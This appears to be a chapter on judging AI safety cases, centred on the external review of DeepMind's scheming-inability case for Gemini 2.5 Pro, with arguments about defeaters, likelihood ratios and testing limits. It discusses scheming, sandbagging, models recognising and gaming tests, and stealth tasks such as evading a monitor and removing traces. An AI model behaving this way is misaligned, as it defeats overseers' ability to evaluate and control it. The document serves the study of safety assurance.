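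Indefeasible confidence is less than certainty, because some doubts always remain. Bloomfield and Rushby require only that someone has examined each remaining doubt and made a conscious decision about it. Overlooking a doubt or ignoring a known one destroys this confidence, so they want developers to search for defeaters as systematically as engineers search for hazards, and to keep the results in the safety case.

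In one of their examples, an engineer supports a claim of reliability by stating that a system "passed *N* tests". A sceptic asks whether this could also be true of an unreliable system. It could, because almost any system will eventually pass *N* tests if nobody counts the failures. The engineer therefore has to state more precisely that the system passed *N* tests in a row and that no other failures occurred. If the records support the new wording, the defeater has improved the argument without further testing.

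Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, assess a case from four perspectives: whether the logic is sound, how probable the conclusion is, how well the argument has stood up to challenge, and what risks remain. The logic comes before the probabilities, because a number attached to a broken argument means nothing. Once every step is deductive, the calculation is simple. If the claims at the bottom are independent, confidence in the top-level claim is the product of the confidence in each. With 20 claims and 95% confidence in each,

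0.95²⁰ = 0.36,

so the reviewer should be only 36% confident in the conclusion. At 99% per claim the figure is 82%. To be 99% confident in the conclusion, the reviewer would need about 99.95% for each claim. If the claims may depend on one another, the reviewer can cautiously add up the doubts, and 20 doubts of 1% leave at least 80% confidence. A long argument in which every single step looks solid can thus give rather weak support overall.

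Bloomfield and Rushby leave open how much confidence is enough. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) faced this question in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, when they applied the method to a safety case about cyberattacks. One claim, that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day, had an unresolved defeater. For the exercise, they assumed that monitoring would find the attacks but might find some of them late, which made the residual doubt minor enough to set aside. If monitoring had missed attacks altogether, the same defeater would have defeated the claim. They concluded that practitioners have to propose their own thresholds for each system and decision.

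The word "credible" also leaves room for judgement. A developer and a reviewer may agree on the list of defeaters and still disagree on which ones a reasonable person should worry about. Nobody can prove that the list is complete, so a reviewer can only report that a serious search found no others.

### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm in this way. The argument has two premises:

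1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most capable humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stealth here means the ability to act without the people in charge noticing. Situational awareness means that a model knows facts about itself and its surroundings, such as the fact that it is an AI system in use at a company, and can act on them. Let *H* stand for "the model can cause severe harm", *S* for "it has the required stealth" and *A* for "it has the required awareness". The argument is then

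*H* → (*S* and *A*)
not *S*, or not *A*
therefore not *H*.

This argument is deductively valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion is the one that matters.

DeepMind supported the first premise partly by comparing AI models with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has been enough to prevent all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI model under comparable oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to do the same. For situational awareness, DeepMind cited a consensus of experts. It supported the second premise with proxy tasks, which are exercises meant to stand in for the real abilities.

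Six outside reviewers examined the argument using Assurance 2.0 and published their findings in April 2026. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, report that each reviewer worked about a day a week for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intended top-level claim beforehand and could comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts. Later, two of them took one branch of the argument each, searched every element for defeaters, and then criticised each other's work. Bloomfield, one of the inventors of Assurance 2.0, co-authored the review, so its favourable view of the method is partly his own.

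### What the top-level claim covered

The reviewers first had difficulty establishing what DeepMind was claiming. In the diagram of the argument, the top-level claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text mostly discusses harm through scheming, and the abstract describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of it. But a misaligned model could also cause harm without scheming, for example by openly pursuing a badly specified goal. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose because it believed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was misaligned. They recommended that DeepMind either narrow the claim or add arguments that address the other ways harm might occur.

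DeepMind's safety case also left "severe harm" undefined. In a separate paper, the company had described it as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and said that society should decide where to draw the line. The reviewers replied that while society has no agreed threshold, the developer has to state which scale of harm the case covers. Drawing on a New York law and a British government scale, they defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

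The reviewers also had no full description of the system. "AI model" could mean the language model alone, or the language model plus its memory, its tools and the software that lets it carry out long tasks. The reviewers therefore wrote their own description, which had eleven components, including the people who assign and review the model's work. DeepMind had mainly tested one component, the language model. Showing that the language model lacks an ability doesn't show that the whole system lacks it. For example, memory and access to documents may give the system more information about its situation than the language model has alone.

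The deployment setting was just as vague. DeepMind wrote of "internal deployment", which could mean its own laboratories or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. The safety case was supposed to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but DeepMind did not tie this limit to anything measurable. Meanwhile, its engineers were presumably working to improve the model's planning and its understanding of other minds, abilities that make a product more useful but also help it act stealthily.

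### Objections to the first premise

Barrett and colleagues looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight without unusual stealth. Their two clearest examples were faulty software changes. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, losing the firm over $460 million. Ordinary controls failed in both cases without anyone having to hide anything, so the reviewers concluded that DeepMind had not established that severe harm requires exceptional stealth.

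How much these examples prove depends on the definition of severe harm, which is missing. The CrowdStrike outage meets the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, but the Knight Capital loss does not. If DeepMind meant events that significantly harm humanity as a whole, even CrowdStrike's few days of crashed computers may not count.

If a company's controls let a disastrous change through by mistake, they give little assurance against a deliberate one. It would therefore be a weak reply for DeepMind's defenders to point out that both incidents were accidents, while the safety case concerns deliberate harm. A better reply is that companies install huge numbers of software changes and very few end like this. That would support the claim that people under ordinary oversight *rarely* cause severe harm, but DeepMind claimed that they *cannot*, which a single counter-example refutes. To rely on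 the weaker claim, the company would have to say how rare such harm needs to be.

The comparison with employees also assumes that AI models receive at least as much oversight as people do and resemble people in the respects that matter for oversight. DeepMind had labelled the supporting evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph, which they regarded as an intuitive analogy. The literature on situational awareness also gave less support than DeepMind suggested. One of the two main sources describes a scenario in which a model needs some awareness to scheme, but doesn't specify how much. The other also discusses alignment failures that require no situational awareness.

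The reviewers also questioned whether a model needs both stealth and situational awareness, as the first premise claims. They argued that stealth alone might be enough, because users may give the model the facts it would otherwise have to work out. Situational awareness alone might also be enough, because a model could do harm openly if the people around it approved. Harm done openly isn't scheming, so the second objection counts more against the broad top-level claim than against the narrower argument in the text.

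If either ability is enough, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks *both*, which is much harder. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that Gemini lacks the stealth, 90% sure that it lacks the awareness, and treats the two questions as independent. The chance that it lacks at least one is

1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%,

but the chance that it lacks both is only

0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

The reader's doubt about the conclusion has grown from 1% to 19%, although the test results have not changed. The reviewers also judged that the tests only weakly supported the claims about the model's abilities in real use.

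The published list contains 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted itself. For instance, it had acknowledged that AI models work faster than people and that economic pressure might lead a company to weaken oversight. This openness helped the reviewers. DeepMind called its defeaters important but said that the safety case would still hold in the near future. It did not estimate the risks or explain why they were acceptable. The reviewers inferred that DeepMind regarded the defeaters as residual doubts, but by the standard of Assurance 2.0 they remained open defeaters and the safety case was incomplete.

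### The three counter-cases

A counter-case organises defeaters into an argument, since a decision-maker given only a list may not see how they add up. Bloomfield and Rushby originally described it as an argument that the top-level claim is false, perhaps written by a separate team with a different viewpoint. Barrett and colleagues used counter-cases to argue only that DeepMind's safety case failed to justify its conclusion in the strong form stated, not that Gemini would cause severe harm.

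In their first counter-case, the reviewers challenged DeepMind's use of tests. Developers worry about "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and DeepMind gave no argument to rule it out. The tests also recorded what the model did in particular tasks, while the safety case concerns what the model is *unable* to do. The reviewers added that other safety-critical industries would never rely on tests alone for a system whose inner workings nobody understands when failure could be this serious.

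The second counter-case concerns oversight. DeepMind didn't specify who would review the model's work, who could stop it or how quickly. The reviewers argued that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and volume of an AI system's output, and that many copies of one model may share the same faults. Human overseers also get tired and come to trust machines that usually work. DeepMind had raised several of these points itself, and the counter-case mostly develops doubts the company had left unanswered.

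In the third counter-case, the reviewers argue that evidence about a product can't justify a high-risk deployment without evidence about the organisation behind it. Tests on one version of a model are weak evidence about the next unless the company controls its updates. Somebody independent has to check the test equipment. The company also needs managers with the authority to resist commercial pressure, and competent staff who report problems without fear of blame. The aviation, nuclear power and medical device industries all require such evidence in addition to product tests.

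A counter-case is easier to complete than a safety case, because one strong defeater is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby compare someone writing a counter-case to an attacker, who needs to find only one weakness, while the defender has to protect everything. The existence of a counter-case is therefore weak evidence of how bad a safety case is. A better test is whether the developer could answer the counter-case's strongest branch. DeepMind could answer much of the second counter-case by publishing a description of its oversight, if that oversight is good. This would not answer the first, because the limits of behavioural tests affect the whole field.

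### A research paper or a deployment decision

Barrett and colleagues also praised much of DeepMind's work. The company made a clear claim of inability, which avoids the harder problem of proving that a model has good goals. It presented the argument in a structured form, designed thoughtful tests and released them for others to use. It was also more open than most developers about how much the argument depended on tests and what might defeat it. The reviewers could find so many faults partly because DeepMind had written the argument down.

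The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, but it isn't clear that it was written to support one. The official description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, which suggests it had some role in the release. But a later version of DeepMind's safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers thought of fourteen possible purposes, including supporting a deployment, offering a template to other developers and heading off regulation.

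If the document was a research paper, some of the criticism is unfair. Researchers who propose a new form of argument don't normally supply a hazard log, a risk target or an account of their employer's safety culture. The reviewers acknowledged that DeepMind might have such documents internally and that they had no access to them, so their findings can't show that DeepMind managed the risk badly.

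But the objections to the reasoning hold under either standard. A research paper that claims severe harm requires exceptional stealth is mistaken if people without exceptional stealth have caused severe harm. Leaving a central term undefined is also a flaw in research. The public also has reason to care whether the published argument meets the deployment standard, which is whether it would be enough to justify using the model. Judging by the reviewers' findings, it would not be. DeepMind could have made clear which standard applied by adding a sentence about the decision the safety case was meant to support, and the reviewers recommend that every developer include one.

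### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has a more general objection to safety cases. According to Hawkins's summary, she believes they encourage confirmation bias. The author starts from the conclusion that the system is safe, looks for evidence that supports it and tends to ignore evidence against it. The problem is worse if the author begins after the system is finished, because by then the company needs a favourable answer. The inquiry into the loss of the Nimrod aircraft reached similar conclusions about its safety case.

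This is a serious problem for outside reviewers, who can find a bad inference in the written argument but can't easily tell when someone skipped a test because the result might have been unwelcome. Even supporters of safety cases accept part of the criticism. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, call it a valid concern that the human judgement needed to check a case is fallible and prone to confirmation bias.

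One reply is to have reviewers argue the opposite case. DeepMind's reviewers took this idea from Leveson herself, and set out to show that the system was *not* safe to deploy. A reviewer with this aim searches where the author had no wish to look, such as in the history of software disasters. But the aim also biases the reviewer. The Knight Capital example may be a small instance of this, since it falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. The developer therefore needs a chance to answer, and someone else has to judge between them. The DeepMind review had only one round, and Barrett and colleagues present it as a first response, not a finished debate.

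Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that reviewers consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is unsafe, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues dislike the idea, noting that its inventors meant the risk case to replace the safety case and that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it. That history is a reason to be cautious about requiring developers to write risk cases, but a weaker reason to stop reviewers from writing counter-cases, which test the developer's safety case without replacing it.

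Hawkins, who works at the University of York, wants the developer's own engineers to look for challenges to a safety case as they write it, instead of leaving this to other people once the argument is complete, as is usual. The engineers would look for challenges each time they add a layer of claims, while the design is still easy to change, and answer them before adding the next layer. Independent reviewers would join at milestones, since they know of counter-evidence from elsewhere and are better at spotting unstated assumptions. Hawkins also recommends recording the answered challenges, so that readers can see the engineers took the doubts seriously, but keeping them outside the main argument to avoid cluttering it.

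Feakins and colleagues, also at York, add that the argument should follow a model through its whole life. Their worked example for an AI system covers two dangers, deceptive alignment and help with weapons of mass destruction. For each, they argue separately about controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. A developer who works this way has to state what it will do about a danger before it knows how the tests will turn out.

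The York proposals deal well with the complaint that safety cases come too late, but less well with confirmation bias, because the engineers who want the system to succeed still decide which challenges are worth recording. Hawkins sensibly tells them to concentrate on significant challenges, but this leaves room for wishful thinking. He has so far illustrated the method only with the simplified pump and says that it needs validation on more complex examples. An outside reviewer can compensate for the engineers' bias by listing dangers and defeaters before reading the developer's list, as Barrett and colleagues recommend. Any serious entry that appears only on the reviewer's list is a good place to start asking questions.

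### How well reviewers find flaws

All these replies assume that competent people who look for flaws will find most of them. There is little experimental evidence on this, but the team behind the DeepMind review informally compared the notes from its first reading with its final results. The pooled notes already contained many of the problems that the structured review later developed, and reviewers with more experience of AI, testing and safety assurance had spotted more. Some good points from the notes were missing from the structured review, such as the point that DeepMind treated scheming as an ability that a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it in part.

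These observations suggest that it helps to have several reviewers read the argument independently, and that Assurance 2.0 may be more useful for developing doubts than for discovering them. The observations can't show what share of the flaws the reviewers found, because nobody knows how many there were. To measure that, an experimenter would have to plant flaws in a safety argument, give it to several groups of reviewers and count what each group missed.

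*CoDefeater* (2024) examines in two case studies whether language models can identify defeaters and suggest new ones to safety analysts. A model that suggests many plausible defeaters could help a small review team, but someone still has to judge which of them matter. As long as nobody knows how many flaws a typical team overlooks, a review that finds no open defeaters is only modest evidence that there are none.

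## Judging how much the evidence supports

Even an argument without gaps depends on its lowest-level claims, which rest on tests, analyses and records. A reviewer needs to check more than whether this evidence fits a claim, because plenty of evidence fits the claim and its opposite almost equally well. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* assesses each test result by whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

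### The likelihood ratio

The answer to that question can be a number. Let *C* be the claim and *E* the evidence. The likelihood ratio is

P(*E* if *C* is true) / P(*E* if *C* is false).

A likelihood ratio of 1 means that the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it doesn't help a reviewer judge the claim. The reviewer starts with the odds on the claim before seeing the evidence. These odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The reviewer then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds.

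Suppose safe models pass a test 95% of the time and unsafe models pass it 5% of the time. A reviewer initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, then sees it pass. The likelihood ratio is 95/5 = 19, so the odds that the model is safe rise from 1:1 to 19:1, and the reviewer should be 95% sure that it is safe.

Now suppose that many unsafe models recognise the test and behave well during it, so that half of them pass. The ratio falls to 95/50 = 1.9, and a pass leaves the reviewer only about 66% sure that the model is safe. The developer would report the same result in both situations, so a safety case that reports only the pass omits the figure the reviewer needs most, which is how often an unsafe model would pass.

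In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) trace the logarithm of this ratio to the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who used it to measure the weight of evidence during the Second World War. They also repeat Good's example of evidence that fits a claim but counts against it. In one possible world, there are 100 ravens, all black, and a million other birds. In a second, there are 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. Somebody picks a bird at random, and it is a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, so a person who started out thinking the two worlds equally likely should now be only about 9% sure that all ravens are black.

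The starting odds matter too, and people tend to forget them. In a standard example, 1% of a population has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of being ill. Bloomfield and Rushby report that when people are asked to estimate this chance, their average answer is 85%.

In safety reviews, people can make the same mistake in the opposite direction. A reviewer who is already 90% sure that a model is safe, and then sees it pass the weak test that half of unsafe models pass, ends up about 94% sure. Nearly all of that confidence was there before the test, even though the final figure makes the test look like strong support. A reviewer should therefore report both the final odds and how much the evidence changed them, so that a reader who began with less trust in the developer can redo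 the calculation.

A second test helps most when an unsafe system that passed the first would probably fail it. If two weak tests are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 1.9, passing both gives a ratio of 1.9 × 1.9 = 3.6, which raises a 50% probability that the system is safe to 78%. But if the unsafe models that recognise the first test also recognise the second, another pass adds no evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about software. After a series of successful tests, further successes are expected, and analysing the code itself would add more evidence.

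### Three questions about a test

Test results describe how a system performed in a test, so someone has to infer from them a claim about the system in use. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend doing this in two steps, first making a claim about "something measured" and then a claim about "something useful". Their example comes from the US Army Air Force, which wanted to know where to put extra armour on its aircraft. Engineers had counted the bullet holes in damaged planes and found 1.73 per square foot on the fuselage and 1.11 on the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald noticed that the count included only planes that had returned, so it measured how much damage each part could take. The engines needed the armour rather than the fuselage, despite having fewer holes per square foot, because planes hit there had not returned.

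For AI tests, the DeepMind reviewers divided the problem into three questions.

Proxy validity is whether a test measures the right thing. The manufacturer of the hospital's linen cart used a dummy as a proxy for a porter, which is reasonable if the cart's sensor responds to shape and less reasonable if it responds to body heat.

Reviewers check whether a result is robust. It may depend on how hard the testers tried, on an arbitrary pass mark, or on a small human comparison group. For example, a model that fails a hacking exercise might succeed with a better prompt or better tools.

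*Does it carry over to real use?* A cart can stop for a dummy on a dry floor in every test and still slide into a porter on a wet one. This third question is usually the hardest for AI, because real use often involves several systems acting together. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that widening a test from a model to a system, and then to several interacting systems, brings in many more sources of variation.

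Reviewers use each question to look for ways an unsafe system could produce the reassuring result. Each way they find brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

### How the reviewers graded DeepMind's tests

DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth or situational awareness it would need to cause severe harm by scheming, so it was reassuring when the model failed DeepMind's tests. The reviewers graded how strongly the evidence supported this argument on a five-point scale, from strong confirmation through moderate, weak and neutral to disconfirmation.

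| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are a good stand-in for the real ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does poorly on the tasks | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in real use | Weak | Weak |

Only two of the five stealth tests gave much support to DeepMind's case. In one, the model had to spot a chance for subversion, carry it out and remove the traces. In the other, it had to phrase forbidden content so that an automatic monitor would miss it. A model with the stealth of the most capable humans ought to do well at both, and Gemini did not. A third test required long-term strategic rule-breaking, but a model could fail it just because it planned badly. The other two were weak evidence about stealth, and the reviewers thought they counted slightly against DeepMind. In one of these, current models swayed people's decisions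 undetected 35% to 56% of the time, though this may reflect persuasiveness more than stealth.

Eleven tests made DeepMind's case for low situational awareness look stronger than it was. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved a broken tool and information in logs, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Failing nearly the same task nine times is much weaker evidence than failing nine different tasks. A model might also understand its situation well but fail because it gives up easily or handles tools badly. And nearly all the tests took place in a single session, whereas a model with memory could learn about its surroundings over weeks.

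The bottom row of the table is weak partly because DeepMind had mostly tested the language model on its own.

The reviewers declined to publish likelihood ratios because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The main disagreements were also about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether their results would generalize, which more exact arithmetic would not settle. The two reviewers who did the weighing found it useful because it made them look at each test from several angles, but they said the outputs were not directly useful.

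This was a reasonable choice, but words such as "moderate" and "weak" are as vague here as they are in statements about risk. A reader can't tell whether weak confirmation should move even odds to 55% or to 75%. A range would have been more informative without implying too much precision. For example, if the reviewers had thought the ratio for a claim was between 1.5 and 4, a reader starting from even odds would know to end up between 60% and 80%, which is far short of DeepMind's "almost certainly incapable".

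### When the model notices the test

Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI model may act differently when it recognises a test. Evaluators told NPR in 2026 that they worry about models becoming more aware of tests and changing their behaviour to pass. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that models have become so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching.

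Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety when unsafe models recognize the test and behave well because of it, since a larger share of them then pass. Recognition by safe models doesn't weaken the evidence, because they would pass anyway. The table below uses the invented test from above, which 95% of safe models pass, and starts from even odds that the model is safe.

| Unsafe models that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief that the model is safe, after a pass | Belief that it is unsafe, after a fail |
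|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 95% | 95% |
| 15% | 6.3 | 86% | 94% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 66% | 91% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 67% |

Even a small amount of test recognition makes a pass much weaker evidence of safety. If recognising tests raises the share of unsafe models that pass from 5% to 15%, the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a passing model is unsafe rises from 5% to 14%. Failures remain strong evidence. Even when half of the unsafe models pass, a model that fails is very probably unsafe, because safe models rarely fail. A developer whose models recognise tests can therefore still learn from failures, but passes, which a safety case needs, lose most of their value as evidence.

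Repeating the test doesn't help, because a model that recognises it once will probably recognise it again. The developer also can't easily find out which row of the table applies. To measure the share of unsafe models that pass, testers would need models that other evidence has shown to be unsafe and that are as good at spotting tests as the model under review.

Tests of ability are weaker evidence if a model might be sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. Its score then shows only the least it can do, while a claim of inability requires knowing the most it can do. DeepMind's reviewers pointed out that treating such scores as reliable assumes the model lacks the cunning the tests were meant to detect. Tests of stealth also stop working, by definition, once a model becomes stealthy enough, and DeepMind gave no reason to think that this had not already happened.

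Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is less pessimistic, and told NPR there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks for the sake of some very long-term goal. Mallen and Selsam can both be right, because Mallen's evidence is about the starting odds, meaning how likely today's models are to be unsafe in this way, while Selsam's worry is about the likelihood ratio. If both are right, a reviewer can be fairly relaxed about a current model while learning little from its latest test, but that confidence may not carry over to a new model trained differently. If Mallen's evidence came from tests that models could recognise, it would have the same problem.

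### What a clean run of tests can show

Some claims are about rates, such as a failure in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses. Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce such a clean run 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one.

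By the rule of three, the 300 successful runs in the manufacturer's safety case show only that the cart fails to stop less than 1 time in 100. If porters step in front of it ten times a night, it could still hit one every ten nights. The manufacturer had promised each porter a yearly risk of injury below 1 in 10,000. If a porter crosses the cart's path 100 times a year and every collision causes an injury, the cart must fail less than once in a million encounters to keep that promise. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 million runs without a failure.

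It is impractical to test aircraft for long enough to show that they meet regulators' safety target, which is for catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flying hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that this would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 aircraft flying continuously, even by a looser standard than the 95% bound.

Aircraft makers get round this by having other reasons for confidence, from the design and from the way engineers built and checked it. In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby show how such reasons combine with experience. Let *c* be the probability that the aircraft has no fault capable of causing a critical failure, and *q* the chance that a faulty aircraft fails on any one flight. The chance of completing *n* flights without a critical failure is

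*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks as the flights add up, but the first stays the same. If the engineers have good reason to be 90% sure that there is no such fault, the chance of a clean record is at least 90% however long the fleet flies. Clean flights so far can raise that chance further. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a result by Strigini and Povyakalo that if *c* is above 0.9 and clean flights so far make up more than a tenth of the total, the chance is well above that minimum even on the most pessimistic assumptions about *q*. Flight tests provide only about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had made over 150 million by 2019. So the initial prediction covers only the first few months of a small fleet. If those months pass without trouble, they justify a prediction for the next few months with more aircraft, and so on.

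An AI developer would have difficulty copying this method. Testing a model is cheaper than flying an aircraft, and 30,000 trials is a manageable number, but the method starts from a *c* of 0.9, which has to come from understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be infeasible to find reasons for that confidence in a machine-learning system after the fact, because the system lacks the structure that would supply them. The record of failure-free use also applies to only one design. A developer that replaces its model every few months has to argue each time that the old record still counts, and it seldom has 90% confidence in the new model to start from.

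The rule of three also assumes that the trials are representative. Thirty thousand prompts drawn from ordinary conversations are poor evidence about a user who spends a week looking for one that causes a failure. Thirty thousand variations on a single prompt are also poor evidence, because they may all produce the same result.

### Doubt about the argument sets a floor

Suppose the developer has run its 30,000 clean trials and claims a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. A reviewer thinks that the trials were probably representative but leaves a 1% chance that something is wrong with the argument, in which case the bound doesn't hold and the failure rate could be anything. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula for this situation. The overall risk is the risk if the argument is right, multiplied by the probability that it is right,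 plus the risk if it is wrong, multiplied by the probability that it is wrong. In the worst case a system whose argument is wrong always fails, so the probability of failure can be as high as

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0101,

or about 1%. This is a hundred times the figure the developer claimed, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt.

More testing of the same kind hardly changes the result. With only 300 clean trials, and so a bound of 1 in 100, the worst case would be about 2%. With 3 million trials, ten thousand times as many, it would still be 1%. The calculation is also too favourable to the tests, because it treats a 95% bound as certain whenever the trials were representative. So when a developer offers a very small number, a reviewer should spend most of the time on how it could be wrong. A safety case that claims a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster per year needs an argument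 that is almost beyond doubt, and 1% would be a modest amount of doubt about most AI arguments developers have published.

It is fair to object that a wrong argument doesn't make a system fail every time. Usually it doesn't, and the second term shows what the developer can do about it. Suppose a separate safeguard would keep the failure rate to 1 in 100 even if the main argument were wrong. The total then becomes

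0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002,

or about 1 in 5,000. The safeguard has cut the worst case by a factor of fifty, which no amount of further testing could have done. It has to be separate, though. If the doubt is about whether the model recognises tests, a safeguard that developers checked with the same tests doesn't count.

### The dispute over a single number

A safety case contains many claims, each with its own evidence and doubts, and a decision-maker wants to know how confident to be in the case as a whole. Safety engineers have proposed many ways to calculate this, usually by giving each lowest-level claim a probability and combining the probabilities level by level. Rushby (2015) admitted in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that there was no satisfactory or generally agreed way to assess arguments whose steps make their conclusions likely but not certain.

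Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve of the proposals and got implausible results from every method by slightly altering the inventors' own examples. In one example, a system's safety depended on engineers having found all the hazards. Lowering confidence in the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.01% reduced the calculated confidence that the system was safe only from about 90% to 86%. In another group of examples, one of some twenty claims was very weak, but it had little effect on the result because the others were strong. In a third, a method averaged two claims at 95% and 50% to get 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten pieces, each still at 95%, raised the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. Graydon and Holloway also complained that the inventors illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them by experiment or against historical cases. They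 concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system may go into service.

Bloomfield and Rushby thought that their own method, Assurance 2.0, would avoid this criticism. They blamed the other methods' problem on using probability both to check whether an argument is sound and to measure how strong it is. Reviewers who use Assurance 2.0 check the logic first, so they would reject an argument with 0.01% confidence in its hazard list before calculating anything.

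Multiplying the confidence in the claims, or adding up the doubts, gives very low figures for large arguments. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, four claims support each claim above them, and confidence in every claim at the bottom is 99%. Confidence falls to 96% one level up, then 85%, then 52%, and is only 7% four levels up. Because aircraft with arguments of this size are very safe, they reasoned that the absolute figure could hardly be right and recommended using it only for comparisons, such as finding the weak parts of an argument.

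By December 2025, in a newer report, Bloomfield and Rushby had stopped recommending either calculation for general use, because the results are always very low and hardly depend on the argument. The earlier figure of 36% confidence from twenty claims at 95% is right if the claims are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, but not if some are alternative reasons for the same thing. If testing and code analysis each miss a tenth of the faults, and miss them independently, only 1% escape both, so having two claims makes the argument stronger. The new method is to work out why a step has several claims and then pick a formula to suit.

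Bloomfield and Rushby also went through Graydon and Holloway's examples. For the hazard list, their new method gives 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9%, and 76.5% when it is 85%, which is much more sensible. Graydon and Holloway had also objected to a method resembling Bloomfield and Rushby's older multiplication, and Bloomfield and Rushby conceded that this objection was a reason to give that multiplication up. They dismissed the split-claim example as contrived, arguing that confidence in each part of a divided test campaign would be lower than confidence in the whole.

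Their reply answers the particular examples, but Graydon and Holloway had asked for validation, which better worked examples don't provide. The reply also depends heavily on the earlier check of the logic. It is easy to reject a claim with 0.01% confidence, but AI developers and reviewers tend to disagree over claims like DeepMind's that its tasks reflect the stealth needed in real use, which a sensible person might put at 40% or at 80%. The whole dispute is whether such a claim is good enough to accept as true, and the calculation begins only after someone has settled that.

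In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a team applied the older formulas to a small, seven-part fragment of an AI safety argument about cyberattacks. They found that 95% confidence in the fragment required 99.3% confidence in each part. They doubted that anyone could be this confident in claims about the future, such as how quickly a company would detect a new kind of attack. The team also asked language models to play a panel of experts and estimate the probabilities, so that outsiders could repeat the exercise. This is a useful feature, but similar models may all make the same mistake.

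*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* reports interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Several doubted that anyone could reduce a large amount of qualitative information to a single trustworthy number. The practitioner with the positive view had used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another, and had found that experts could supply useful estimates for them.

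Avoiding numbers can also be dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. They also give an example of numbers misleading people. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers had serious worries about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that left out much of the uncertainty. Someone needed to ask what the phrase meant in the first case and what the estimates were based on in the second.

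An overall confidence percentage for an AI safety case is currently too fragile to base a decision on. Rough numbers for individual claims are more useful because they show where people disagree. If the developer puts a claim at 95% and the reviewer puts it at 60%, they know what to discuss next. The DeepMind reviewers didn't calculate an overall figure because the argument still had unanswered objections. They recommend that reviewers ask the developer how confident it is in the top-level claim, or at least which parts of the case it considers weakest.

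## Access to the evidence behind a published case

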